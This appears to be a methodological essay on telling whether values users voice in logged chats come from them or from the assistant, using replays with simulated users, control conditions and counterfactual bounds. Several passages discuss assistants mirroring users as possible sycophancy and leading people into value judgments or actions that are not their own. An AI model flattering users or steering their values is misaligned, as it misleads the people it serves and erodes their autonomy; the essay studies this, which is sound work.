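# Rerunning logged conversations with other assistants to find which values come from the user

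## What a conversation log shows about a user's values

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for help with code and homework, and also with decisions about their own lives. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that about 6% of a large sample of conversations from March and April 2026 were requests for personal guidance, and that 26% of those concerned work and careers. People who ask for such advice tend to say what matters to them, and researchers can search the stored text for these remarks. But the assistant's replies express values too, so some of the values a user states may have come from the assistant. Replay is a proposed way to find which ones come from the user. Researchers rerun the conversation with a different assistant and see which of the user's statements recur.

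In an invented example, a woman tells an assistant that a firm in another city has offered her a better-paid job, and asks whether she should take it. She mentions that her father lives near her. The assistant makes a few points about salary and rent, then asks how often she sees her father and how she would feel about living further away from him. She answers, and the assistant's next two replies are also about family. In her fourth message, she writes that being near family matters more to her than money.

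A turn is a single message from the user or the assistant, and a log is the stored text of all the turns in order. A value statement is a passage in which a user says or clearly implies that something matters to them or should guide a choice. The woman's fourth message is a value statement. Her earlier remark about her father doesn't count because it only states a fact, which she could have mentioned out of affection, worry, or a practical concern, such as his having a spare key to her flat. If she had written that she could never do that to her father, the implication would be clear enough to count.

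### Explanations that fit the log

At least four explanations fit what she wrote. She may have held the value for years and would have told any assistant so, whether or not it asked about her father. She may have held it but mentioned it only because the assistant's question drew it out, and would not have brought up family in a conversation about rents and pension schemes. She may have had no settled view and adopted one from replies that treated closeness to a parent as what was at stake. This is plausible because experiments such as *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) find that talking with a language model can temporarily shift people's value priorities. Or she may have said that family comes first to be polite, after being asked about her father three times, while she was still thinking about the money.

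The explanations differ on what she thought before she opened the chat, what she would have written to a different assistant, and what she would tell a friend a week later. The log records none of this, and her sentence is consistent with every explanation. More than one can also be true at once. Someone may hold a value weakly before a conversation and more strongly after it, and this is probably more common than any one explanation being true on its own.

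Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had the same problem with 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. They wanted to know how often an assistant leads people into value judgments that are not authentically theirs. A transcript usually doesn't show a person's authentic values, so they had nothing to compare the judgments with. They mostly counted conversations with the potential for such distortion, such as those where a user hands moral judgment to the assistant. They also looked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as expressions of regret. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, signs of distorted actions in 0.018%, and no signs of distorted value judgments.

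That zero should not reassure anyone much, and Sharma and colleagues warn against reading it as absence. Adopted values can also be expected to leave few traces. People who sent a message that the assistant had drafted sometimes came back and wrote "it wasn't me", but a person who has adopted a value now holds it and may see nothing to regret.

### What *Values in the Wild* recorded

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) recorded both users' values and Claude's in *Values in the Wild*. They started with 700,000 conversations from a week in February 2025, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then removed conversations that mostly called for factual answers, so they dropped questions like "What's the capital of France?" but kept ones like "Should I change careers?" That left 308,210 conversations, or 44%.

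Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the transcripts, and no researcher did. It had separate instructions for identifying the assistant's values and the user's, and it recorded each value as a label of one to four words. It could infer values from the assistant's choices, but out of respect for privacy, it could record only those user values that were stated explicitly. Huang and colleagues give the example of a user who is choosing between a resort and a campground for a family reunion and writes that the event should strengthen family bonds. The model should record "family bonds" but not "economic inclusivity", because the user only alluded to the difference in cost. The instructions also excluded plain requests for technical help and text that a user had pasted in for editing but hadn't written.

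This rule is somewhat narrower than the definition of a value statement above, which includes what a user clearly implies. Under the explicit-only rule, 54.9% of the conversations contained no user value. A different prompt in the same study, which classified how Claude reacted to the user, counted values that the user "expresses or strongly implies" and returned "no values" for only about 36%. The wording probably explains much of that gap, though other differences between the prompts may have contributed.

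The labels vary widely. Huang and colleagues illustrated their method on a few conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. One user insisted that currency trading is forbidden under Islamic law, and received the labels "religious conviction" and "Islamic law adherence". Another wanted shorter titles for some artificial cakes in a web shop, and received "clarity", "conciseness" and "efficiency". Both sets of labels describe the text fairly, but only the first gives much information about the person.

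Six reviewers checked the labels on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. The user-side labels matched the reviewers' judgment in 93.8% of cases, give or take 5.6 points. The study did not test whether the reviewers would have agreed with one another. Still, the labels seem to be decent summaries of what users wrote. The reviewers had no more evidence than Claude did about where the users got it from.

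### The mirroring figures

Huang and colleagues call it mirroring when the same label appears on both sides of a conversation. Authenticity appeared on both sides in 1.7% of conversations and clarity in 1.1%. These low rates should be compared with how often each label would appear on both sides by chance. Users stated authenticity in 3.8% of conversations and Claude expressed it in 6.0%. If the two were independent, authenticity would appear on both sides in 3.8% × 6.0%, or about 0.23%, of conversations, rather than the observed 1.7%. The table repeats this calculation for the most frequent mirrored pairs. The first three columns of figures come from Huang and colleagues, and the last two are calculated from them.

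| Value | User states it | Claude expresses it | Both | Both, if unrelated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| authenticity | 3.8% | 6.0% | 1.65% | 0.23% | 7.2 |
| clarity | 2.2% | 16.6% | 1.08% | 0.37% | 3.0 |
| professionalism | 1.5% | 22.9% | 1.07% | 0.34% | 3.1 |
| efficiency | 2.6% | 6.6% | 0.95% | 0.17% | 5.5 |

So users' values and Claude's are connected, but the calculation gives the same result whichever side influences the other. Claude expresses authenticity in 43% of the conversations in which a user states it, which looks like Claude echoing people. Users also state authenticity in a little over a quarter of the conversations in which Claude expresses it, which looks like people echoing Claude. Both percentages are calculated from the same 1.65% of conversations, those in which the user and Claude both express authenticity.

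A conversation can end up in that 1.65% in at least three ways. First, the user may state the value and Claude may follow. The procedure produces some of this mirroring, because the model was instructed, when labeling the assistant's side, to look for places where Claude endorses the user's values and helps the user achieve them. When a user asks for authenticity and gets help with it, both sides will often get the label. Second, Claude may bring up the value and the user may adopt it. Third, neither may influence the other, and both may get the label because of the task. The three tasks with the most "authenticity" conversations were writing marketing content, writing fiction and preparing career materials. If someone wants a cover letter that doesn't sound canned and an assistant tries to write one, both will get the label because a good cover letter sounds authentic.

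The job-offer conversation would add one to the count for a pair such as "family bonds" and "family bonds", and it would do the same if the woman had started by giving her views on family and the assistant had just gone along with them.

Breaking the figures down by Claude's attitude doesn't show which values came from the user either. Mirroring occurred in 20.1% of conversations in which Claude supported the user's values, 15.3% of those in which it reframed them and 1.2% of those in which it strongly resisted them. The higher rate in supportive conversations doesn't establish that Claude follows users whom it supports. If the woman had taken her value from the assistant, its next reply would presumably have supported her in it, and the conversation would still have been counted in the supportive group.

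Anthropic's *Values in the wild*, a shorter account for general readers, describes mirroring a user's values as sometimes appropriate and sometimes "pure sycophancy" (agreeing in order to please), and says the results don't show which. Both readings assume that Claude follows the user. The paper is more careful, listing as a limitation that its method does not capture whether the human's value or the assistant's came first. Huang and colleagues add that they often assume the assistant depends on the user, since the user speaks first and the assistant is there to help.

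That assumption must be right for many conversations. The person with the artificial cakes did not learn from Claude to want short titles. Research on style also gives the assumption some support. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured how far users and models in WildChat adapt their wording to each other. The models adapted to users far more than people adapt to one another, while users adapted to the models about as much as they would to another person. But this evidence concerns wording, and it still shows users adapting to the models. Users who speak first may also not state a value until they have read some of the assistant's replies. The woman has read three by the time she states hers.

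### Whether the order of turns would settle it

*Values in the Wild* did not record the order, but a later study could. *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026) kept the turns in sequence for stories that people wrote with a language model. The model moved in the same emotional direction as the person's preceding turn in 58.9% of turns, and the person moved with the model in 49.2%. These figures alone aren't evidence of influence, because the plot can lead both writers in the same direction, as when a story heading toward a funeral gets sadder whoever writes the next paragraph.

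The job offer has the same problem, but worse. The woman mentioned her father, then the assistant wrote about family, and she stated her value only after that. The assistant may therefore have been responding to a value she already held. An assistant that is good at picking up hints will dwell on family with the users who care about it, and many of them will later say so. A researcher who sorted thousands of logs by who first discussed a value explicitly would then repeatedly find that the assistant did, even if it had never changed anyone's mind.

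More conversations don't remove the problem. Anthropic returned to the subject in July 2026 with *Claude’s values across models and languages*, which used 309,815 conversations. The study labelled users' values by the same process as Claude's and held them constant statistically, so that a difference between two Claude models would not simply reflect different users. This is sensible if the users brought their values with them, but if they picked up some of those values from Claude during the conversation, it removes part of the difference under study. The labels can't distinguish the two cases, and Anthropic says it did not measure how the differences between models affect users.

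### Changing the assistant

None of these studies shows what the same person would have written if the assistant had been different. Anthropic acknowledges this limit in its guidance conversations, where transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind. Researchers can try to estimate the difference by replaying a conversation. They keep the woman's opening message word for word but give it to another assistant, perhaps one that discusses the job without dwelling on her father. She is not there to answer it, so a user simulator, which is a language model instructed to play her, writes her later messages. The instructions can be quite short. A prompt in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) supplies a goal, some demographic facts and the conversation so far, and asks for the user's next message. The researchers run this many times with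 each assistant and count how often the simulated woman writes that family matters more than money. If the statement appears about as often without the original assistant, that assistant's interest in family probably did not produce it. If it mostly disappears, it depended on something in the replies, though she may still have held the value all along. Parts of this procedure already exist. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) simulates the users of coding agents from their recorded sessions and lets them respond to a different agent. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reran participants' own messages with other assistants, so that only the model varied, and examined the reply that followed. Nobody seems to have published the whole test for values on ordinary chats, so the evidence for or against it has to come from work on its parts.

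## Measuring whether a value statement depends on the assistant

A single replay of the job-offer conversation would be weak evidence, because language models pick their words partly at random. Even with the same assistant, the simulated woman might say she puts family before money in one run and not say so in the next.

### Recurrence rate, persistence and dependence

Statisticians compare conditions using potential outcomes, which are the results a single case would have under each condition, including conditions that never occurred. Here the conditions are the two assistants. Let Y(orig) be 1 if the value statement appears in a conversation with the original assistant, and 0 if it doesn't. Let Y(neut) be the same for a neutral assistant, one meant not to favour any value. People dispute whether such an assistant exists, but the arithmetic is the same for any comparison assistant. For the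 woman's real conversation, Y(orig) is 1 because the log contains her sentence. Nobody knows Y(neut), because she had the conversation only once.

Replays use a simulated user, so researchers can produce either outcome as often as they like. The recurrence rate is the share of replays with a given assistant in which the statement appears. In symbols, with the bar read as "given":

R(orig) = P( Y(orig) = 1 | her opening turns )

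R(neut) = P( Y(neut) = 1 | her opening turns )

The wording may differ from run to run, so "I'd rather earn less and stay close to my family" would count as a recurrence of her sentence. The test doesn't apply to a value she states in the opening turns, because every replay keeps those turns word for word, whichever assistant replies.

Persistence means that the statement continues to appear after researchers replace the original assistant, and R(neut) measures how often it does. Dependence is the fall in the recurrence rate:

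dependence = R(orig) − R(neut)

A statement can show both, and many probably would. Dependence can also be negative, if the statement appears more often with the neutral assistant than with the original one.

### The two controls

The researchers need replays with the original assistant as well as the neutral one, because the log is a single conversation that they picked for containing the statement. Anything picked because it happened once will tend to happen less often on repetition, even if nothing else changes. If the statement came back in 24 of 100 neutral replays and the researchers compared these only with the log, its rate would appear to have fallen from 100% to 24%, but part of that fall would have nothing to do with the assistant.

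Replaying the conversation with the original assistant corrects for this. The rate at which the statement recurs in those replays, R(orig), replaces the log's misleading 100% as the baseline. If the statement also recurred in only 24 of 100 runs with the original assistant, the estimated dependence would be zero.

This control also shows when the test is uninformative. If the statement recurs in only 2 of 100 replays with the original assistant, the measured dependence can't exceed 0.02, and researchers should draw no conclusion about where the value came from. The woman may have made the remark by chance, or the simulator may be a poor substitute for her. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) states a consistency condition under which setting variables to the values they already had should not change the outcome. A replay with the original assistant restores the logged conditions,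 except that a simulator writes the user's later turns. Very low recurrence rates across many logged statements would therefore suggest that the simulator is the problem.

The other control accounts for the subject of the conversation. People who ask about a job in another city often bring up family, and a language model may do the same when playing any user who asks about one. So researchers also start replays from other users' openings about job offers elsewhere, again with the neutral assistant, and count how often the same statement appears to get the background rate, R(other). If that rate were 22 in 100, researchers could learn almost nothing about the woman from the 24 in 100 that her own opening produced.

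The result depends on which openings are used for the other users. If all of them also mention a parent living nearby, the background rate will include that detail's effect on the simulator, and the comparison will measure only the effect of what else is particular to the woman's opening, such as her phrasing. If none of them mention a parent, the effect attributed to her will also include the whole effect of one remark about her father. Either choice can be reasonable, but a researcher should report which it was.

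### The job offer in numbers

Suppose researchers run 100 replays in each of three conditions (all counts here are invented). The statement recurs in 60 replays that start from the woman's opening with the original assistant, and in 24 that start from her opening with the neutral one. It appears in 6 replays that start from other users' openings with the neutral assistant.

Dependence is 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36. The usual formula for a difference between two proportions gives the margin of error at 95% confidence:

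1.96 × √( 0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 100 ) ≈ 0.13

The interval for dependence therefore runs from about 0.23 to 0.49. With the neutral assistant, the woman's opening leads to the statement more often than other people's openings do, by 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.18, give or take 0.10. The recurrence rate with the original assistant is the sum of 0.06 that the subject produces anyway, 0.18 tied to her own opening, and 0.36 that depends on the original assistant. Comparing the neutral replays directly with the log would have put the dependence at 0.76, more than twice as high.

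The margins of error cover only chance variation between replays. Running 400 replays per condition would halve them, but if the simulator is too agreeable, the estimate will still be wrong.

The 0.36 can also depend on what the user brought to the conversation. An assistant that responds to hints may draw the statement out of this woman because she mentioned her father, but not out of users who didn't mention theirs. A fourth set of replays could check this by running the original assistant from other users' openings. If the statement appeared in 42 of those 100 replays, against 6 with the neutral assistant, the original assistant would be producing it in many kinds of people who ask about moving for work. If it appeared in 8, the effect would be mostly confined to openings like hers. The dependence is 0.36 in both cases, but the second result would be much stronger evidence that the assistant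 drew out something that was already there.

### The probability that the assistant was necessary

Dependence describes the replays as a group. Someone reading the woman's log might want to know something narrower. Given that she did make the statement to the original assistant, how probable is it that she wouldn't have made it to the neutral one? Tian and Pearl call this the probability of necessity, or PN:

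PN = P( Y(neut) = 0 | Y(orig) = 1 )

We can interpret the recurrence rates by imagining that each of the 100 replays with the original assistant has a twin in which the same simulated woman, in the same mood, talks to the neutral assistant instead. The statement appears in 60 of the originals and 24 of the twins, but researchers run the two sets separately, so they can't tell which twin belongs to which original.

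At most 24 of the 60 originals with the statement can have a twin that also contains it. In at least 36 of them, then, the statement disappears when the assistant changes, and 36/60 = 0.60. At the other extreme, all 24 twins with the statement may belong to the 40 originals without it. In that case the statement disappears from all 60 and the probability of necessity is 1. Tian and Pearl derive the general bounds, which in this notation are:

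( R(orig) − R(neut) ) / R(orig) ≤ PN ≤ min( R(orig), 1 − R(neut) ) / R(orig)

In the example, the lower bound and R(orig) are both 0.60 by coincidence. If the statement had reappeared 30 times with the neutral assistant, the lower bound would have been 0.50.

The table shows three ways of pairing the same two sets of 100 replays. In the middle column, the statement is equally likely to appear in a twin whether or not it appears in the original.

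| | Greatest overlap | No connection | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement with both assistants | 24 | 14.4 | 0 |
| Only with the original | 36 | 45.6 | 60 |
| Only with the neutral one | 0 | 9.6 | 24 |
| With neither | 40 | 30.4 | 16 |
| Probability of necessity | 0.60 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

Which column applies depends on the third row. It counts cases in which the original assistant suppresses the statement, meaning that the user would have made it to the neutral assistant but didn't make it to the original one. The probability of necessity is exactly 0.60 only if there are no such cases. Tian and Pearl call the assumption that there are none monotonicity. Epidemiologists call it "no prevention" because in their field it means that exposure to a risk factor never protects anyone from the disease.

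Suppression is plausible in conversation. The original assistant repeatedly asks about the woman's father, and some simulated users may respond by talking about his health for the rest of the chat, without weighing him against the salary. A neutral assistant that lists pay and distance side by side might prompt those users to weigh the two. If the original assistant suppressed the statement in 10 of the 100 pairs, 14 pairs would contain it on both sides and 46 only with the original, and the probability of necessity would be 46/60, or about 0.77. Further replays wouldn't reveal the number of such cases, because each replay uses only one assistant.

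The lower bound is still useful. It depends only on the ratio of the two rates, here 0.60/0.24 = 2.5, and equals 1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required an exposure to more than double the risk of a disease before holding someone responsible for it. When the risk more than doubles, the probability of necessity must exceed one half, as long as nothing else connects the exposure with the disease. The point estimate in the woman's case meets this standard, but the lower bound is estimated from 100 replays per condition and has a 95% interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.73, so these replays don't quite establish that the original assistant was more likely necessary than not.

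These bounds also require the choice of assistant to be unrelated to what the user would say anyway. Researchers can ensure this in replays by assigning the assistants, but they can't with logs alone, since people who like to talk about family may prefer a particular assistant. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) restates the bounds that still hold in that situation for "Responders", the cases in which an outcome occurs with a treatment and wouldn't occur without it. Without further assumptions, their share could be as low as zero whatever the data. So even a large collection of logs from both assistants couldn't show that a value statement ever depended on which assistant the user had.

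A yes-or-no outcome is also somewhat crude. With the neutral assistant, the woman might say she'd miss her family a bit, which is weaker than putting them before money but still shows that she values them. Researchers could grade the statement from absent to emphatic. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the calculation to graded outcomes, but an exact answer still requires an assumption that data cannot validate. Without that assumption, researchers can only put bounds on the answer.

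### A precedent in recommender systems

The question of what someone would have come to want under a different system is older than chat assistants. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, for the software that decides which videos, posts or products a site shows each user. In that setting, the assistant's counterpart is the policy, a rule that picks the next list of items based on what the user has seen and chosen so far. What people see can change what they like, so a site's choice of policy also shapes its users' future tastes to some degree.

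Carroll and colleagues first forecast what a user will like after a further period with a new policy, given her history so far. They trained a neural network on past histories to predict each user's next choice. The network first estimates the user's preferences, then a formula that the researchers assume they know converts those preferences into a choice. To make a forecast, they have the new policy pick a list of items, then they draw a choice from the network's prediction, add both to the history and repeat. A replay uses much the same loop, with an assistant's replies instead of lists of items.

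A forecast starts with a user whom the old policy has already influenced. If that policy has pushed her tastes to an extreme, the forecast starts there and misses how she got there. So Carroll and colleagues also tried to estimate what the same user's preferences would have been if the new policy had been in use from the first step. They used two networks. The first estimates her initial preferences from the recorded interactions. The second learns to reconstruct her behaviour from that estimate, and the researchers can then run it forwards with a different policy.

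Forecasting is the easier problem because the data contain examples of the right answer. A network that predicts a user's fifth choice from her first four can learn from the fifth choice she made, and a site can check a forecast for a new policy by deploying it. But no dataset contains the same user's history under a policy she never encountered. The backward step also estimates only her initial preferences, not the rest of her state of mind, such as what she expected the site to show her next. Any error in this starting point carries into every later step.

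Carroll and colleagues simulated all their users, so they could look up the users' preferences and measure how accurate their estimates were. Estimates of what would have happened under the other policy were somewhat less accurate than forecasts. The test was also easier than a replay would be. The other policy was a random recommender, used to approximate having no recommender, and it offered the same mix of items whatever the user did, so the researchers didn't have to simulate the exchange step by step. A replay would require that simulation because an assistant's replies depend on what the user has just written.

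Replay also uses less of the record. Carroll and colleagues estimated a user's initial preferences from her whole history, whereas a replay keeps only the opening turns, which the woman wrote before the original assistant had much chance to influence her. Her later messages contain more information about her, but they also reflect the assistant's influence, and separating the two would require a model of how values change during a conversation. Carroll and colleagues could learn such a model from 7,500 simulated histories, and they only had to model clicks on a list of items, which are much simpler than sentences about one's father.

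### A similar user and this user

A hundred replays from the woman's opening produce new conversations each time. They estimate what a user who wrote that opening would say to the neutral assistant, not what this particular woman would have said. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinction for generated text. Recurrence rates come from interventions, which change something and produce new text unrelated to any text from before the change. A counterfactual instead starts with one existing text and works out how it would have come out with the change.

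The two questions can have different answers even if the simulator is perfect. Of the users who might have written the woman's opening, 24% would make the statement to the neutral assistant, so the probability for a similar user is 0.24. But the log shows that this woman made the statement to the original assistant. If some of these users hold the value firmly and would tell any assistant about it, she is more likely than the rest to be one of them. If the original assistant never suppresses the statement, the 24 users in 100 who would make it to the neutral assistant are all among the 60 who would make it to the original, so her probability is 24/60, or 0.40. With suppression, it can be lower, down to zero.

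A researcher who wants to know whether an assistant tends to produce statements about family can use the rates without mentioning any individual. Telling the woman that her stated value came from the assistant requires the harder quantity.

### Reusing the random noise

One way to get closer to the individual is to hold the randomness fixed. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible token, and a sampler then draws one. The Gumbel-max method is one way to make the draw. The sampler gives each token its own random number, from a distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the highest total of:

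log( probability of the token ) + random number

Each token comes up with exactly the probability that the model gave it, but all the chance is now in the random numbers, or noise, and fixing these determines the text. Someone can change an earlier part of the text, let the model recompute its probabilities, and reuse the same noise to see how the rest would have gone.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, explain the method with a choice between two tokens, A and B. The model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the sampler picks A. If a change in the text moves the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the sampler must pick A again when it reuses the same random numbers. Suppose those numbers were 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B. Adding each to the natural log of its token's probability gives totals of −0.31 and −0.42, and the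 sampler picks A because its total is higher. After the change, the totals are −0.16 and −0.70, so the sampler still picks A, by a wider margin. If the change had instead made the tokens equally probable, the totals would have been −0.49 and −0.19, and the sampler would have picked B. The sampler switches to another token only if that token becomes more probable relative to the recorded one, a property that Chatzi and colleagues call counterfactual stability.

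For the job offer, researchers would infer the noise behind the woman's recorded messages, replace the assistant, and have the simulator generate her messages again with the same noise. The noise would represent everything about her and that day that the opening turns leave out. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator while the model is writing, but a person has no such state to save. Ravfogel and colleagues infer the noise afterwards. The recorded token must have had the highest total at its position, so their algorithm samples only random numbers that would have produced that result.

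This inference assumes that the model wrote the text. That was true in the main experiments of Ravfogel and colleagues, except for the first five words of each sentence, which came from Wikipedia. The woman's messages, however, were written by a person. An algorithm can still find noise that would have made the simulator produce them, but that noise absorbs every difference between the simulator and the woman. If she used a phrase to which the simulator assigns a very low probability, the inferred noise will make that phrase much more likely, including when the simulator replies to a different assistant. The result describes a simulator that happened to write what she wrote, and how well it describes her depends on how good the simulator was to begin with.

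Shared noise also does less to keep two texts similar once they start to diverge. Chatzi and colleagues generated a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed only her name, to Maeve, and reused the same noise. The first sentences stayed nearly the same, but Lyra ended up alone and full of regret, while Maeve regained a lost love. A replay makes a larger change, since it replaces a whole reply with one from a different assistant. The noise is also tied to positions in the text, so if a message starts with one extra word, the words after it get different noise than they did in the original.

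Token-level counterfactuals pose a further difficulty for measuring persistence. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) points out that they always raise the probability of the token that was observed. In the paper's example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If the bear is replaced with a lion, reusing the noise favours option 2 again, even though option 2 is now to face the animal and is no longer the cautious choice.

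In the woman's messages, this favours the words "family" and "money" whatever the neutral assistant has been saying, which biases the result towards persistence. It could also go wrong in the other direction, because "money matters more to me than family" uses nearly all the same words.

It is reasonable to lean somewhat towards persistence, since her having made the statement is evidence that she would have made it elsewhere, but the method fixes the size of that lean by assumption. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) uses shared noise to compare models, and stresses that this leaves each model's output rates unchanged and affects only which outputs are paired. In the job offer example, the 60 and the 24 stay the same and only the pairing of twins changes. The paper also proves that when there are only two possible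 answers, each one token long, and the sampler has the stability property, all the switches go in one direction. If making the statement were a single choice of that kind, shared noise would give the greatest overlap in the table above and a probability of necessity of exactly 0.60 for any two assistants with these rates, even if one of them really did suppress the statement in some users.

Both Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of drawing tokens give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. Replaying conversations cannot show which way gives the right counterfactuals for a person.

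A more modest use of shared noise, to reduce the number of replays needed, avoids this problem. Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer samples to compare similar models, but almost as many as usual when the models were very different. Sharing noise between the simulated users would at best narrow the margin on the woman's dependence from 0.13 to about 0.09, if all switches were in one direction. The gain would probably be smaller over several turns with two quite different assistants.

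Pona and colleagues propose working with meanings instead of tokens. They label what the recorded text means, infer the noise behind the label, find which labels are probable in the new situation, and generate text to match. This avoids the confusion between the bear and the lion, and it needs only the model's outputs, not its internal probabilities. In one test, they altered GPT-2 XL, an older language model, to write biographies of women instead of men. The person's profession, which was the label, changed in 4% of cases with their method and in 40% with the token-level one.

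Pona and colleagues count it as a success when the label stays the same. That makes sense for professions, because changing someone's gender shouldn't turn a surgeon into a nurse. The obvious labels for values would be ones such as "puts family before money", but with the job offer, whether the label should stay the same is the question being tested. A method that keeps it the same 96% of the time would find persistence in nearly every case.

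### From persistence to ownership

Suppose that a statement recurs almost as often with the neutral assistant as with the original one, and much more often than from other users' openings. It is natural to conclude that the value is the user's own. That conclusion needs several assumptions that the recurrence rates can't supply:

- The simulated user reacts to each assistant roughly as the real one would. User drift, in which the simulator turns into a different kind of person depending on the assistant, would break this. So would look-ahead bias, in which information from later in the log reaches the simulator and makes the recorded statement recur with any assistant.
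- The neutral assistant doesn't produce the statement itself. The background rate will reveal an assistant that steers everyone towards family, but not one that does so only when a user mentions a parent.
- The opening turns are free of the original assistant's influence. The woman may have talked the offer over with the same assistant a week earlier and begun the logged conversation with a view that she took from it.
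- The other users' openings are similar enough to hers that the difference reflects something about her, and not just a difference in the questions people asked.
- For a claim about this woman, as opposed to users like her, some assumption about pairing holds. The usual candidate is that the original assistant never suppresses the statement.
- People hold the values that they would state to any assistant. Putting family before money is also the respectable thing to say, and someone might say it to every assistant she meets and then take the job.

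## How a logged conversation is rerun with another assistant

To get real counts for the job-offer example, researchers would have to take seven steps:

1. Choose a logged conversation and a value statement in it, and write down what will count as the same statement.
2. Choose where the opening turns end.
3. Give the opening turns to the comparison assistant and let it reply.
4. Have the user simulator write the next user message, and let the two continue for a fixed number of turns.
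5. Check whether the value statement appears in any of the simulated messages.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times, and do the same for the two controls (the original assistant, and other users' openings).
7. Compare the rates.

No published study appears to take all seven steps for values. The most developed replay systems simulate users of coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run programs. These systems are meant to find which agent works best for a given person, so they mostly treat what the person wants as fixed. A values test can't make that assumption, which is the reason for most of the changes it would need.

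### Choosing the conversation and the statement

Many logged conversations are unsuitable for rerunning. In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started with 11,260 recorded coding sessions and kept 109, just under 1%, partly because they needed to restore the original files and check the outcome. A chat about a job offer is easier to restart, but researchers would still have to leave out conversations that rely on an attached contract or a web page that has since changed.

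Researchers should describe the statement before they run any replays. Wu and colleagues take this precaution with their scoring. A language model writes one list of goals for each task, and the same list is used for every agent. For the woman with the job offer, the description might be "says or clearly implies that being near family should count for more than pay". Someone who wrote it after reading the replays might be tempted to broaden it to include "I'd miss my dad".

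### Where the opening ends

In that conversation, only the woman's first message is free of the original assistant's influence. Her second answers the assistant's question about how often she sees her father, and her third follows another of its replies about family.

Cutting the conversation after the first message gives the simulator little information about the user. In short conversations with real users, *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that the first message covered 56% of what the user was trying to get done. The share is probably lower for values, because people who want help have a reason to describe the task immediately but not to explain what matters to them. General-purpose models that played the user revealed much more of the task in the first message than people did. A replay keeps the real user's first message, but the simulator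 could still reveal too much in the second. It would then state the value regardless of what the assistant had just written, which would look like persistence.

A later cut gives the simulator more information, but it also keeps more of the original assistant's replies. If the opening includes the woman's second message, it must also include the question she was answering, or her answer makes no sense. *SWE-WhatIf* starts four of its 89 tasks from a later message and gives the earlier turns to both the agent and the simulator as history. In a values test, the question about her father would then look like one of the comparison assistant's own earlier replies, and the assistant might continue in a similar way. After a cut at the third message, it would write only one reply before the point where she made her statement, so the test would measure the effect of changing that one reply.

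Running several cuts doesn't quite solve this. Suppose the statement recurs with the neutral assistant in 24 of 100 replays after a cut at the first message, 35 after a cut at the second and 52 after a cut at the third. The increase could mean that her later messages reveal more about what she already valued, or that the original assistant's questions had influenced her by then. It is probably safest to use the first message alone for the main result and report the later cuts beside it.

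Earlier chats can affect even a user's first message. They can also affect the replies of an assistant with memory, which keeps notes from past conversations and reads them before responding. If the original assistant asked about the woman's father because its notes mentioned his illness last spring, a rerun without those notes doesn't restore the original conditions, even with the same model. Researchers could use only chats with memory switched off, or the first conversations on new accounts, but they still wouldn't know what the woman had discussed with a different assistant. There seems to be no published estimate of how much earlier chats shape a first message.

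### Running the assistants

Each replay needs a fresh copy of the assistant with no memory of the other runs. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did this in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* when they replayed sessions in which people had built web apps, games and similar things with an agent. Each replay ran until the simulated user stopped or had written 30 messages, and their standard simulator wrote more messages than the real users had. A longer conversation gives the simulated user more chances to make any given statement, so a values test should allow the same number of messages in every condition. The woman made her statement in her fourth message, so each replay would need three simulated messages after the first. With 100 replays in each of three conditions, testing this one statement takes 900 assistant replies and 900 simulated messages.

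The original assistant may no longer be available, since companies retire models. One possible substitute is another model given a prompt from *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*. The prompt contains the logged conversation and instructions to reproduce the assistant's side with light paraphrasing. If the user says something new, the model should reply helpfully while staying consistent with the log. This would be a risky control for values, because the substitute can read the woman's statement in the log before the simulated woman has written anything, so it may steer her towards it more than the original assistant did.

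Assistants also differ in ways that are unrelated to values but still affect the simulator. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) ran one simulator against assistants with five reply styles. The simulator completed 62.8% of workflows correctly when the assistant reported only success or failure, and 92.8% when the assistant restated what it had just tried, because the restatements served as a memory for the simulator. An assistant that opens each reply with "You mentioned that your father lives nearby" would likewise remind the simulator of him without expressing any view about family. In the study, making the simulator track its own history reduced the standard deviation in correct completion rates across the five styles from 12.4 percentage points to 2.0.

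### Three ways to supply the user's later turns

Resending the woman's recorded messages is the simplest method, but her replies would almost immediately stop matching the assistant's questions. The neutral assistant may ask about pension schemes, for example, and receive the answer "About once a week, usually on Sundays". Resending the messages would also make the test pointless, because her fourth message already contains the value statement, so the recurrence rate would be 100% with every assistant.

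Wu and colleagues use a conditional script instead. They turn each recording into a prompt that states what the user wanted and when the user stepped in. After each of the agent's turns, the simulator stays silent by default but can send a message suited to the situation. The simulated sessions look natural. Four people compared real and simulated sessions in pairs and mistook the simulated one for the real one in 46% of 312 judgments, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

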